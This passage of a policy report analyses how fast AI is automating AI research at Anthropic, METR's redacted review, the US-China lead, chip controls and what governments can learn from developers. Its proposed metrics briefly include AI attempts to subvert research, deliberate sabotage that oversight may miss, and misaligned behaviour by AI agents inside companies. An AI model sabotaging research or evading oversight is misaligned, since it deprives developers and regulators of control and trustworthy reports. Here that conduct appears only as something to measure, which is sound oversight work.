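The first step separates progress due to better methods from progress due to larger training runs. If methods used to provide two thirds of progress, training compute provided the other third. For total progress to double while training compute grows at its old rate, methods must provide five thirds of the old total, so compute multipliers must accumulate 2.5 times as fast as before. If methods used to provide only half of progress, compute multipliers must accumulate three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, which allows for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it came from AI.

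The second step goes from methods to researchers. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, with exponents of 0.5 each, and that experiment compute keeps growing at its old rate. Researcher uplift then has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or between 4 and 9. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Uplift if methods improve 2 times as fast | Uplift if methods improve 3 times as fast |
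|---|---|---|
| Labour exponent 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Labour exponent 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Labour exponent 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Labour exponent 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| Labour exponent 0.5, with experiment compute rising in step | 2 | 3 |

The last row applies Tadepalli's argument to Cotra's calculation. If Anthropic gave its faster researchers proportionately more computing power, they would need an uplift of only 2 to 3. The attribution dispute therefore affects Cotra's answer as much as the exponent does.

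The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so uplift has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. Cotra suggests that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift may now be about 10, though it could be substantially higher or lower.

In the growth model, with λ and β both at 1 and software efficiency normally tripling each year, an initial uplift of 4 would have to reach 10 after five months to keep methods improving at twice the old pace. To keep them improving at three times the old pace, uplift would have to rise from 9 to about 56 over the same period. Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore near the low end of what these assumptions imply. With β at 0.5, which means ideas get harder to find more slowly, the initial uplift of 4 would have to reach only about 6.

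Cotra's estimate is of serial uplift, which Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have matched by hiring any number of people. Cotra finds the estimate surprisingly close to the informal figure of 12 from Anthropic's staff. The third step also explains how an uplift that large could only double the pace, since much of the extra effort would go into finding harder improvements.

The match is weak confirmation, though. The figure of 12 comes from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, and Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The calculation is also sensitive to the acceleration it starts from. If the true acceleration were 1.4, which is the figure for all developers, and methods had previously provided two thirds of progress, the first two steps would give an uplift of only about 2.6.

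### The overall pace as a trigger

The pace of model improvement tracks what a government cares about more closely than uplift or the share of AI-written code does, because it measures the models themselves. It also already reflects bottlenecks. If researchers produce ten times as much code but are held up waiting for chips, the index will not rise any faster.

However, a change in pace takes time to detect. Anthropic's old trend was 13.6 points a year, so if that pace doubled, new models would rise above the trend line by only about 1.1 points a month. They would take five months to get as far above it as Mythos Preview was on its own, and until then an analyst could hardly tell a doubling from one unusually good model. This delay is in addition to the months that faster research takes to produce better models.

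In Anthropic's case, the scores began rising faster around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2 times, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, an outsider, had forecast a much smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

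The delay would matter most if progress is compounding. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which assumes compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, a single doubling doesn't show that compounding has begun. If the extrapolation is right, a trigger that needs a year of scores would go off when it was almost too late to act. A government could get scores earlier from unreleased models, but only with the developer's cooperation or a legal right to the data.

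A precise threshold would also be hard to defend. A trigger set at 1.5 would have gone off under METR's main analysis, but not when METR included all developers or under some of the alternative assumptions about difficulty. Someone who wanted a particular policy could choose the analysis that supported it. A government could reduce this problem by choosing the benchmarks, baseline and method in advance, but it would have to replace benchmarks as they became too easy for the models, and each replacement could change the slope.

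Models can also start improving faster for reasons other than AI automating research. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as their predecessors, and Epoch AI links that acceleration to changes in how developers trained and ran models. A trigger based on pace alone could have gone off then, for reasons that had little to do with recursive self-improvement.

A government could also require evidence about what caused the acceleration, such as records of experiment compute and of what AI agents contributed. But if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute causes much of the acceleration, restricting a rival's supply of research chips would slow its progress whether or not AI had begun to automate research. A government that wanted to slow a rival this way would have little reason to wait for the index to speed up.

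## From one developer's speed to a country's lead

METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers one American company. Whether that speedup extends the United States' lead over China depends on how much Chinese developers have sped up.

### Calendar lead and capability lead

The calendar lead is how many months the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. The capability lead is the gap between their capabilities at one moment. When both improve at the same steady pace, a longer calendar lead means a larger capability lead, but if the pace changes, one lead can change without the other.

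Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader's pace doubles. Three months later the follower reaches the same stage, and its pace doubles too. It is still three months behind, but the leader now achieves in three months what used to take six, so the capability lead has doubled. If both sides instead double their pace on the same day, perhaps because they adopt the same AI tool, the capability lead doesn't change and the follower can cover it in six weeks instead of three months. The calendar lead keeps growing only if the follower speeds up less than the leader.

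One year after the leader's pace doubles, the two sides stand as follows:

| What the follower does | Capability lead (months of earlier progress) | Calendar lead (months) | Lag counted backwards (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles its pace on the same day | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doubles its pace three months later | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Speeds up by half on the same day | 9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Does not speed up | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |

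The last column is included because published estimates of the gap with China measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present score. This equals the calendar lead when both sides move at the same pace, but understates it when the follower is slower. In the bottom row, a published estimate would be 7.5 months, although the follower needs 15 months to catch up.

Compounding makes the capability lead grow even if the calendar lead doesn't. Suppose a follower stays three months behind the leader in the growth model with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The leader's software starts out 1.5 times as efficient as the follower's. That ratio rises to 2.2 after the leader's software has doubled five times and to 4.4 after ten doublings.

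Which lead matters depends on what a government wants it for. The capability lead matters on the day two countries' systems are used against each other, while the calendar lead matters to defenders who need time to prepare. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this lag gives advance notice of when a capability will be available without the developer's safeguards. If progress speeds up but the lag stays at three months, defenders get the same notice of a bigger jump in capability.

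### How far behind Chinese models are

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind closed models is a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

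The lag depends heavily on which date is used. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and because a finished model doesn't improve, the lag has grown by a day every day since. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. On that date, the company was only 52 days behind.

Epoch AI put the average lag from January to May 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its own index. An earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166, and K3.1 Pro matches that model on Raschka's index. Fable 5.2, the current leader, scored 174 in a later issue by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026). So K3.1 Pro is probably also about 8 points behind, but in December those 8 points amounted to three months instead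 of four. Faster progress would shorten the lag in this way, though the comparison mixes two indices and rests on a single pair of models.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In AISI's December tests on three simulated networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, and AISI concluded that the gap was broadly unchanged.

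Public benchmarks may also understate the follower's lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of only about 3%, while on Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro is 8% below the leader. Each percentage describes the capability lead on one scale, and converting it to months requires knowing how fast scores on that scale are rising.

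These estimates allow a rough test of whether the American lead has started to reinforce itself. Suppose Chinese developers were three months behind in October 2025 and then kept to their old pace. If the American pace doubled at that point, a backward count in December 2026 would give about 8.5 months. If it rose only 1.4-fold, METR's figure for all developers, the count would be about 6 months. Raschka's figure is 3 months, so Chinese developers seem to have sped up about as much as their American rivals on general benchmarks. The test can't rule out a growing lead among unreleased models, which companies use first for their own research.

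### What lets a follower keep up

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far fewer chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. In Greenblatt's formula, a developer with a seventh of the leader's experiment compute and equal labour has only 42% of the leader's research input. If λ and β are both 1 and software efficiency triples each year, its lag in software alone should settle at almost ten months.

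The totals explain part of the discrepancy, because the American share is divided among several competing developers and serves customers around the world, while the Chinese share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Ideas and capabilities also pass between the two countries in at least six ways.

Publication is the simplest way for methods to spread. Google researchers described the transformer in a paper in 2017, and every developer has used it since. Open-weight models also spread methods, because anyone can study how they work. American developers can learn from Moonshot's models as easily as Chinese developers can. Staff who change employers bring knowledge of what failed, which papers tend to leave out. This knowledge is especially valuable to a company with few chips, because it lets the company run fewer experiments.

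A country could quickly close the gap by stealing the weights of a model able to do AI research. It would then have the leader's automated researchers as well as its product, though with fewer chips it could run fewer copies. The gap would open again when the leader built its next model, unless the country could steal that too or use its copies to do research fast enough to keep up.

The most disputed channel is distillation, or training on a rival's outputs. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), warned that its growing use could undercut the chip controls. American developers strengthened their defences in 2026, and for about two months Chinese companies released no flagship model. Sceptics took this as proof that the Chinese companies depended on copying. A Chinese commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), calls Moonshot's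 K3.1 Pro the counterexample, because the company released it with the new defences in place. Moonshot attributes the gains of its previous model, K3, to its own design changes, such as a new optimiser and a more efficient form of attention.

If distillation were the main reason Chinese models stay close, K3.1 Pro should have been further behind at release than K3 was. By Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and K3 was 95. One release can't settle the question, since Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences went up.

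Distillation also works only on models that the follower can query, and so does the sixth channel, buying access to the models that speed up research. If a leader's best model gives its own staff an uplift of 4 and the follower's tools give only 3, the follower's research would be about 15% slower on the same number of chips, by Greenblatt's formula. A developer that kept its best models to itself would therefore have a small self-reinforcing advantage, but it would give up the revenue from selling them, which could be large. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term contest between open and closed models as a question of economics more than ability, with revenue paying for further investment. Withholding a model helps only until the follower has an equally good one, which currently takes about three months.

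Chinese developers are also trying to speed up their own research with AI. Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed technology forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. According to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026), she added that her field had begun to see an "implementable and actionable path" to it. Her audience was full of policymakers and investors, so she had reason to sound confident. Her remarks and Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model show that Chinese companies intend to automate research, but not how far they have got. This report has no Chinese figure comparable to Anthropic's 26%.

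### The American controls of 2026

The US government imposed two very different controls in 2026. The November rule on rented computing applies worldwide, but suppliers need a licence only if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between sites.

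The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule formally abolishes an export control on model weights from a January 2025 regulation that the Trump administration never enforced.

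BIS justified the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through third countries, and didn't mention research automation in its announcement. A week later, according to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing to Chinese customers.

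The other control applied to finished models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Chow reports that Anthropic had released a Mythos model to the public three days earlier. The two withdrawn models became available again on 1 July.

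Withdrawing a model stops new distillation and takes a research tool away from rivals. But rivals keep the outputs they have already collected, and domestic customers lose the tool too. If the developer can keep using the model internally, its lead grows over everyone else, including its American competitors.

### What a follower loses with half the chips

Suppose controls halve a follower's experiment compute. Greenblatt's formula gives compute an exponent of 0.45, so the follower's software progress slows by about 27% (0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73). The slowdown would be 19% with an exponent of 0.3 and 37% with Ho and Whitfill's exponent of two thirds. If better methods provide two thirds of all progress, the 27% slowdown reduces the follower's overall pace by about 18%, before counting the effect of smaller training runs.

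As long as people supply the research labour, the follower partly recovers, because it uses up ideas more slowly and easier ones remain for later. If its compute resumes growing at the old rate from the lower level, and the other assumptions are unchanged, software progress returns to 90% of its normal pace after about 13 months. The follower ends up about three and a half months further behind and stays there.

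Automation makes the same cut much more damaging. Automated researchers run on chips too, so a follower that relies on them entirely loses half its research labour, as well as half its experiments, when it loses half its chips. If λ is 1, its software progress slows by half, so a stage that takes the leader six months takes the follower a year. If research also compounds, the follower loses more time at every stage, so a constant advantage in chips produces a growing lead in calendar time.

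A lead could become self-reinforcing this way, but only if research is almost fully automated and the returns to research are high. Research is not yet that automated, and it is uncertain whether the returns are high, so denial today would achieve something closer to the 27% than the 50%.

Less advanced chips might also be enough for some of the work. An automated researcher is a trained model running on inference chips, and Chinese analysts think domestic chips can increasingly run such models. One analyst, quoted by Tao (2026) in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, says Huawei's and Cambricon's processors can already handle many inference tasks. A country could then have plenty of automated researchers but too few chips for their experiments.

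### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. Under strict enforcement, the US government restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. The gap then doubles from 6x to 12x in 2027. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers, and the gap peaks at 7x in 2027.

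By 2030 the result depends just as much on how quickly China expands its own chip production:

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

For any given rate of Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead, but the policy may affect that rate. Experts told AFP that tighter restrictions give Beijing more incentive to develop its own chips (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026). If strict enforcement led to fast production and a transactional policy to slow production, the gap in 2030 would be 5x either way, though strict enforcement would still have given the United States a much larger advantage in 2027. Someone could reasonably accept that tradeoff if they expect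 AI research to become fully automated in 2027 or 2028, or reject it if they expect gradual progress into the 2030s.

China probably can't expand production very fast. Tao reports that SMIC, its largest chipmaker, raised its total capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026, and quotes an industry expert who says the most advanced lithography machines are still a bottleneck. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

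Other published ratios look similar but measure different things. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that banning all exports of American AI chips to China in 2026, with no smuggling, would let the United States obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China. Allowing sales of Nvidia's B30A chip would reduce this to less than 4 times. These figures appear to cover one year's new supply, which a ban affects at once, whereas Rhodium counts all available computing power, including chips installed years ago. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute put Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and possibly 17 times by 2027. That ratio is per chip, so China could offset some of it by making more chips.

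### How soon denial takes effect

A country's existing chips keep working, so stopping new sales hurts it only gradually. Bogaart and colleagues report that the world's new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If a follower's total capacity would otherwise have grown at that rate, then nine months after a complete stop in supply it would have half the capacity it would have had. A partial stop would take longer to have the same effect.

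| What the government withholds | Time until it has a large effect | What the follower still has |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Days | Outputs already collected, open-weight models |
| Rented computing | Up to 90 days under the November rule | Chips at home, rentals below the threshold |
| New chips | About nine months | All installed chips |
| Chipmaking machines | Longer, since only future chips depend on them | Installed machines and chips |

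The effect takes even longer to appear in published models. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, so the next one after K3.1 Pro in October 2026 would be due around April 2027. Moonshot could do much of the work on that model before the February deadline. It expects the interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Even if each new model were still about two months behind at release, yearly releases would raise the average lag from about five months to about eight, because the newest model would on average be three months older.

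That roughly matches other forecasts. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell why, because American companies restricted access to their models at about the same time as the government restricted chips (The Information, *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*).

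These delays are long compared with the acceleration that a trigger is meant to catch. A halt in chip sales takes nine months to halve China's computing power. At twice the old pace, the leader makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in eighteen months. If research is compounding with r = 1.2 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the leader's pace also rises by another third over the nine months. With the higher exponents that Chan and colleagues used, the pace almost doubles. A government that had waited for METR's estimate in November 2026 before stopping chip sales would have halved China's computing power by about August 2027, 22 months after Anthropic's scores began to rise faster.

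Anthropic concluded in April 2025 that chip controls would give the most leverage only if the government imposed them immediately. Starting early, though, also gives China more time to build replacements before the acceleration arrives. A government could shorten the wait by relying on controls over rented computing and model access, which work within days or weeks. But a follower can get around these controls most easily, by using chips at home and open-weight models that are only about three months behind.

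## What a developer's own government can see

A government that wants to act before automation shows up in released models needs data from inside the companies. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government should be in the best position to get it. Officials can learn about research automation through these channels:

| Channel | What it shows | How often | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
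| Company posts | Code share, researcher uplift, AI's share of research work | When the company chooses | Usually nobody |
| Risk reports | Overall acceleration, mostly in words | About every six months at Anthropic | Outside reviewers, by agreement with the company |
| Securities filings | Code share and output, company thresholds | When the company files | Investors can sue over false statements |
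| Embedded evaluators | Overall acceleration and its causes | Once so far at Anthropic | The evaluator, though the company can redact |
| California's SB 53 | Risks from internal use of models | Normally every three months | A state office receives summaries |
| EU code of practice | Training compute, risk assessments | With each major model | The EU's AI Office |
| US testing framework | What a model can do | Before release | Government testers |
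| White House Accord audits | Not yet settled | Not yet started | Auditors hired by the companies |

### Posts, filings and laws

Nearly all the public figures on code, uplift and AI's share of research come from company posts, and outsiders usually can't check them. After Anthropic published its fourfold productivity figure, Redwood Research asked for the wording of the survey question, how long people had spent answering it and what the company's leaders thought the actual speed-up was. Redwood added that Anthropic could reasonably stop publishing such surveys if it didn't find them informative.

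Companies have to be more careful in securities filings. Anthropic reported how much code Claude writes in its October filing. More importantly, it said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It said it based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Filings are still a poor way to track automation, because a company can stop reporting a figure that investors don't need.

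California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, provides the most regular channel of information. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, as Chan and colleagues note. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. A company could comply without giving any figures for uplift or pace.

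Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The act requires developers to disclose some information about their computing power, which many companies stopped publishing in 2024. This information helps analysts estimate how much of a model's improvement came from better methods, but not determine whether people or AI found those methods.

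Toner and colleagues concluded that California's SB 53 and the EU code do little to reveal how automated AI research has become. The AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. SB 53 could still help because it protects employees at AI companies who report dangers. Most other whistleblower protections cover only illegal conduct, so they may not help someone who wants to report that research automation is moving dangerously fast.

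The US testing framework gives officials access to the models themselves. According to Lawfare, a June 2026 executive order called for companies to let the government examine their top models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration would not disclose details of the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*), so outsiders can't tell whether the testers ask about AI research automation.

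Tests before release also miss models that a company never releases. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such models can speed up research inside the company. METR relied partly on scores from unreleased models to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-time jump.

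The newest channel comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Some auditors may therefore start before anyone has settled what they should check, and it is unclear whether they will look at research automation.

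### One risk report, two versions

In their risk reports and safety policies, companies compare themselves with thresholds they have chosen, and these thresholds measure different things. As Chan and colleagues described them in March 2026, Anthropic's threshold measured pace and would be reached when two years of 2018–2024 progress were compressed into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold was closer to researcher uplift. A model would reach it if, compared with how researchers worked in 2024, it helped them as much as giving each one a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A government therefore couldn't compare the two companies' results, even if both reported honestly.

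A company can also change its threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the policy changes since the previous report.

Anthropic published that report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

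METR also read a private version, which was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just below 2 was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement matched the central estimate, but nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough to tell a figure just below 2 from one just above it. A government with a trigger set at 2 would have concluded from the public version that the trigger had not been met, and from the private version that it might have been.

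The outside review also came late. METR published it on 5 November, almost four months after the period the report covered had ended. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it would have made progress in that time that used to take more than seven months.

Reviews can still improve what the public sees. METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its monitoring of how fast research was accelerating, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. After the review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

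### What METR saw and what it could publish

To assess the overall pace, METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October. According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic provided metrics on the main training stages, figures for the computing used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed staff. Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

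METR chose its own methods and conclusions, and Anthropic decided which non-public information to redact. METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up.

METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing but can't judge how strong the missing evidence was. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

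This problem is worse because the hidden data is open to interpretation. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another team might have reached a different number from the same data.

Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. That analysis would be especially useful to a government considering denial, because it bears on whether the acceleration can continue. The public can read that METR found no clear bottleneck over the next year, but can't check which ones it looked for or how it ruled them out.

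METR's other work shows that outside reviews don't always involve such heavy redaction. Four companies took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risk that AI agents misbehave inside the companies that build them. Apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Anthropic also removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote that it could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it.

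One possible explanation is that evidence about research speed reveals more trade secrets than evidence about safety. Another is that Jurkovic and colleagues had less to reveal, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. If trade secrets are the reason, a government should expect public access to be worst for evidence about research speed, which is what matters for a trigger.

Anthropic's concern is reasonable, particularly for anyone who favours denial. A denial strategy would protect secrets such as how a company speeds up its research, so publishing the evidence for a trigger could help the rivals the strategy targets. This is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping it from the government that has to make the decision.

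### What governments have received

Britain has provided the clearest public test of that distinction. On 27 November 2026, the House of Commons committee for business and science asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify.

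The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something, but does not prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

White also mentioned that Dario Amodei had just proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. To enforce it, officials would need a way to measure the speed, and probably the kind of evidence that Anthropic had just declined to provide.

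The letter praises Anthropic's work with Britain's AI Security Institute but doesn't say whether the institute has seen the redacted material. No American agency appears to have said publicly that it has seen the material. In November, Mowshowitz repeated a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

US officials may know more than the public record shows. Participants in the Georgetown workshop who had worked in government praised AI companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure rules could discourage this sharing, because company lawyers would control what staff tell officials. Rules can also go out of date as people learn which figures matter.

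Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers of disclosure if informal sharing is not enough, with detailed figures for the government and general ones for the public. The government could start with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already has voluntary partnerships with companies. It could also compel disclosure under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, or seek a new law.

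### Fourteen metrics

A government with the power to ask for data would still have to decide what to ask for. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics because they think no single one tracks automation well. Some measure how far research is automated or how fast AI improves, while others measure whether people can still supervise the work. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for four of the metrics, possibly as industry-wide totals.

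| Group | Metrics | Suggested for confidential reporting to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's performance on research tasks; AI compared with people and mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; improvements in compute efficiency | None |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
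| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisational | Number and performance of researchers; how computing power is divided; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | How computing power is divided; computing's share of research spending |

Computing's share of research spending is one of the easiest measures to calculate, because companies already track the costs for budgets and taxes. In 2024, computing made up about 59% of OpenAI's combined spending on research compute and salaries. If spending on computing doubled while salaries stayed the same, the share would rise to 74%. That rise could mean that AI agents were taking over work from people, but it could also mean that the company was doing larger training runs or that chips had doubled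 in price.

To tell these cases apart, a government could ask how the company divides its computing power between training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers. Suppose customers use 40 units and internal agents use 4. If the company grows and both figures double, agents still use a tenth as much as customers. If customer use doubles to 80 units but agent use rises to 24, agents use three tenths as much, which suggests AI is doing more of the research.

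Even this ratio can mislead. If customers cut their use from 40 units to 20, the ratio of agents' use to customers' would double from a tenth to a fifth without agents doing any more work. If agents became more efficient, they might do more research with less compute. A government should therefore ask for the amounts as well as the ratio. The same data would show whether experiment compute has grown faster than before, which is the evidence missing from the dispute over how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI.

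The question about high-stakes decisions covers the part of research where people still matter most. Whenever a company approved a large training run, for example, staff would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they accepted largely unchanged. If AI's role grew from analysis to recommendations over several model generations, that would suggest it was starting to direct research. But the answers would be subjective, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

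A time-tracking metric isn't on the confidential list, but it could narrow the wide range of uplift estimates that Kwa's equations give for Anthropic's latest code output. Software that records what is on researchers' screens could show how much of their time they now spend coding. It would miss time spent thinking away from a computer, and some employees would object to the monitoring.

Reporting industry-wide totals would protect each company's secrets but could hide one company getting further ahead of the rest. If four equally large companies report an average pace 1.25 times the old one, all four may have sped up by a quarter, or one may have doubled its pace while the others stayed the same. A government worried about a self-reinforcing lead needs to be able to distinguish these two cases.

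Most of these figures would come from the companies themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate automation if it feared government intervention. A company that wanted export controls on its foreign rivals could have an incentive to overstate it. Outside organisations could collect the data with standard methods, which would help with both misreporting and the differences in how companies may categorise their work and computing.

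Many of the metrics also change only after automation has happened. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last job people still do, such as setting research direction, could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

### What more data might not settle

Even complete and accurate data might not settle the disagreement at the Georgetown workshop over what will happen next. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. The doubled pace at Anthropic fits each of these pictures:

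| Picture of automation | What happens | What a doubled pace would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more and more research, and each gain speeds up the next | An early stage of runaway growth |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more research, but the gains are too small to sustain the acceleration | A temporary speed-up |
| Amdahl's law | AI automates some tasks, and the rest limit the overall pace | Progress towards a limit |
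| Expanding pie | People keep finding new work that AI can't yet do | Faster research that still depends on people |

A higher share of work done by AI wouldn't settle whether to expect an explosion either. People who expect one would take it as a sign that the remaining human tasks are disappearing. Sceptics could answer that AI has automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and that the rest are different in kind.

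Toner and colleagues rank research skills in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. At the time of their report, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They warn that there may be little data on those levels until shortly before full automation, when a government would have very little time to respond. As a partial solution, they suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from one level to the next.

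Some data could still help distinguish the four pictures. If researchers keep moving into new kinds of work as AI takes over their old work, that supports the expanding pie. A government could look for this in regular reports on how researchers spend their time, if companies add categories as new kinds of work appear. If the categories were fixed, research would seem to be approaching full automation even if researchers were busier than ever with work outside those categories.

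## What a rival government can infer

A foreign government can't subpoena an AI company or send evaluators into it, so it has to infer from outside how far the company has automated its research.

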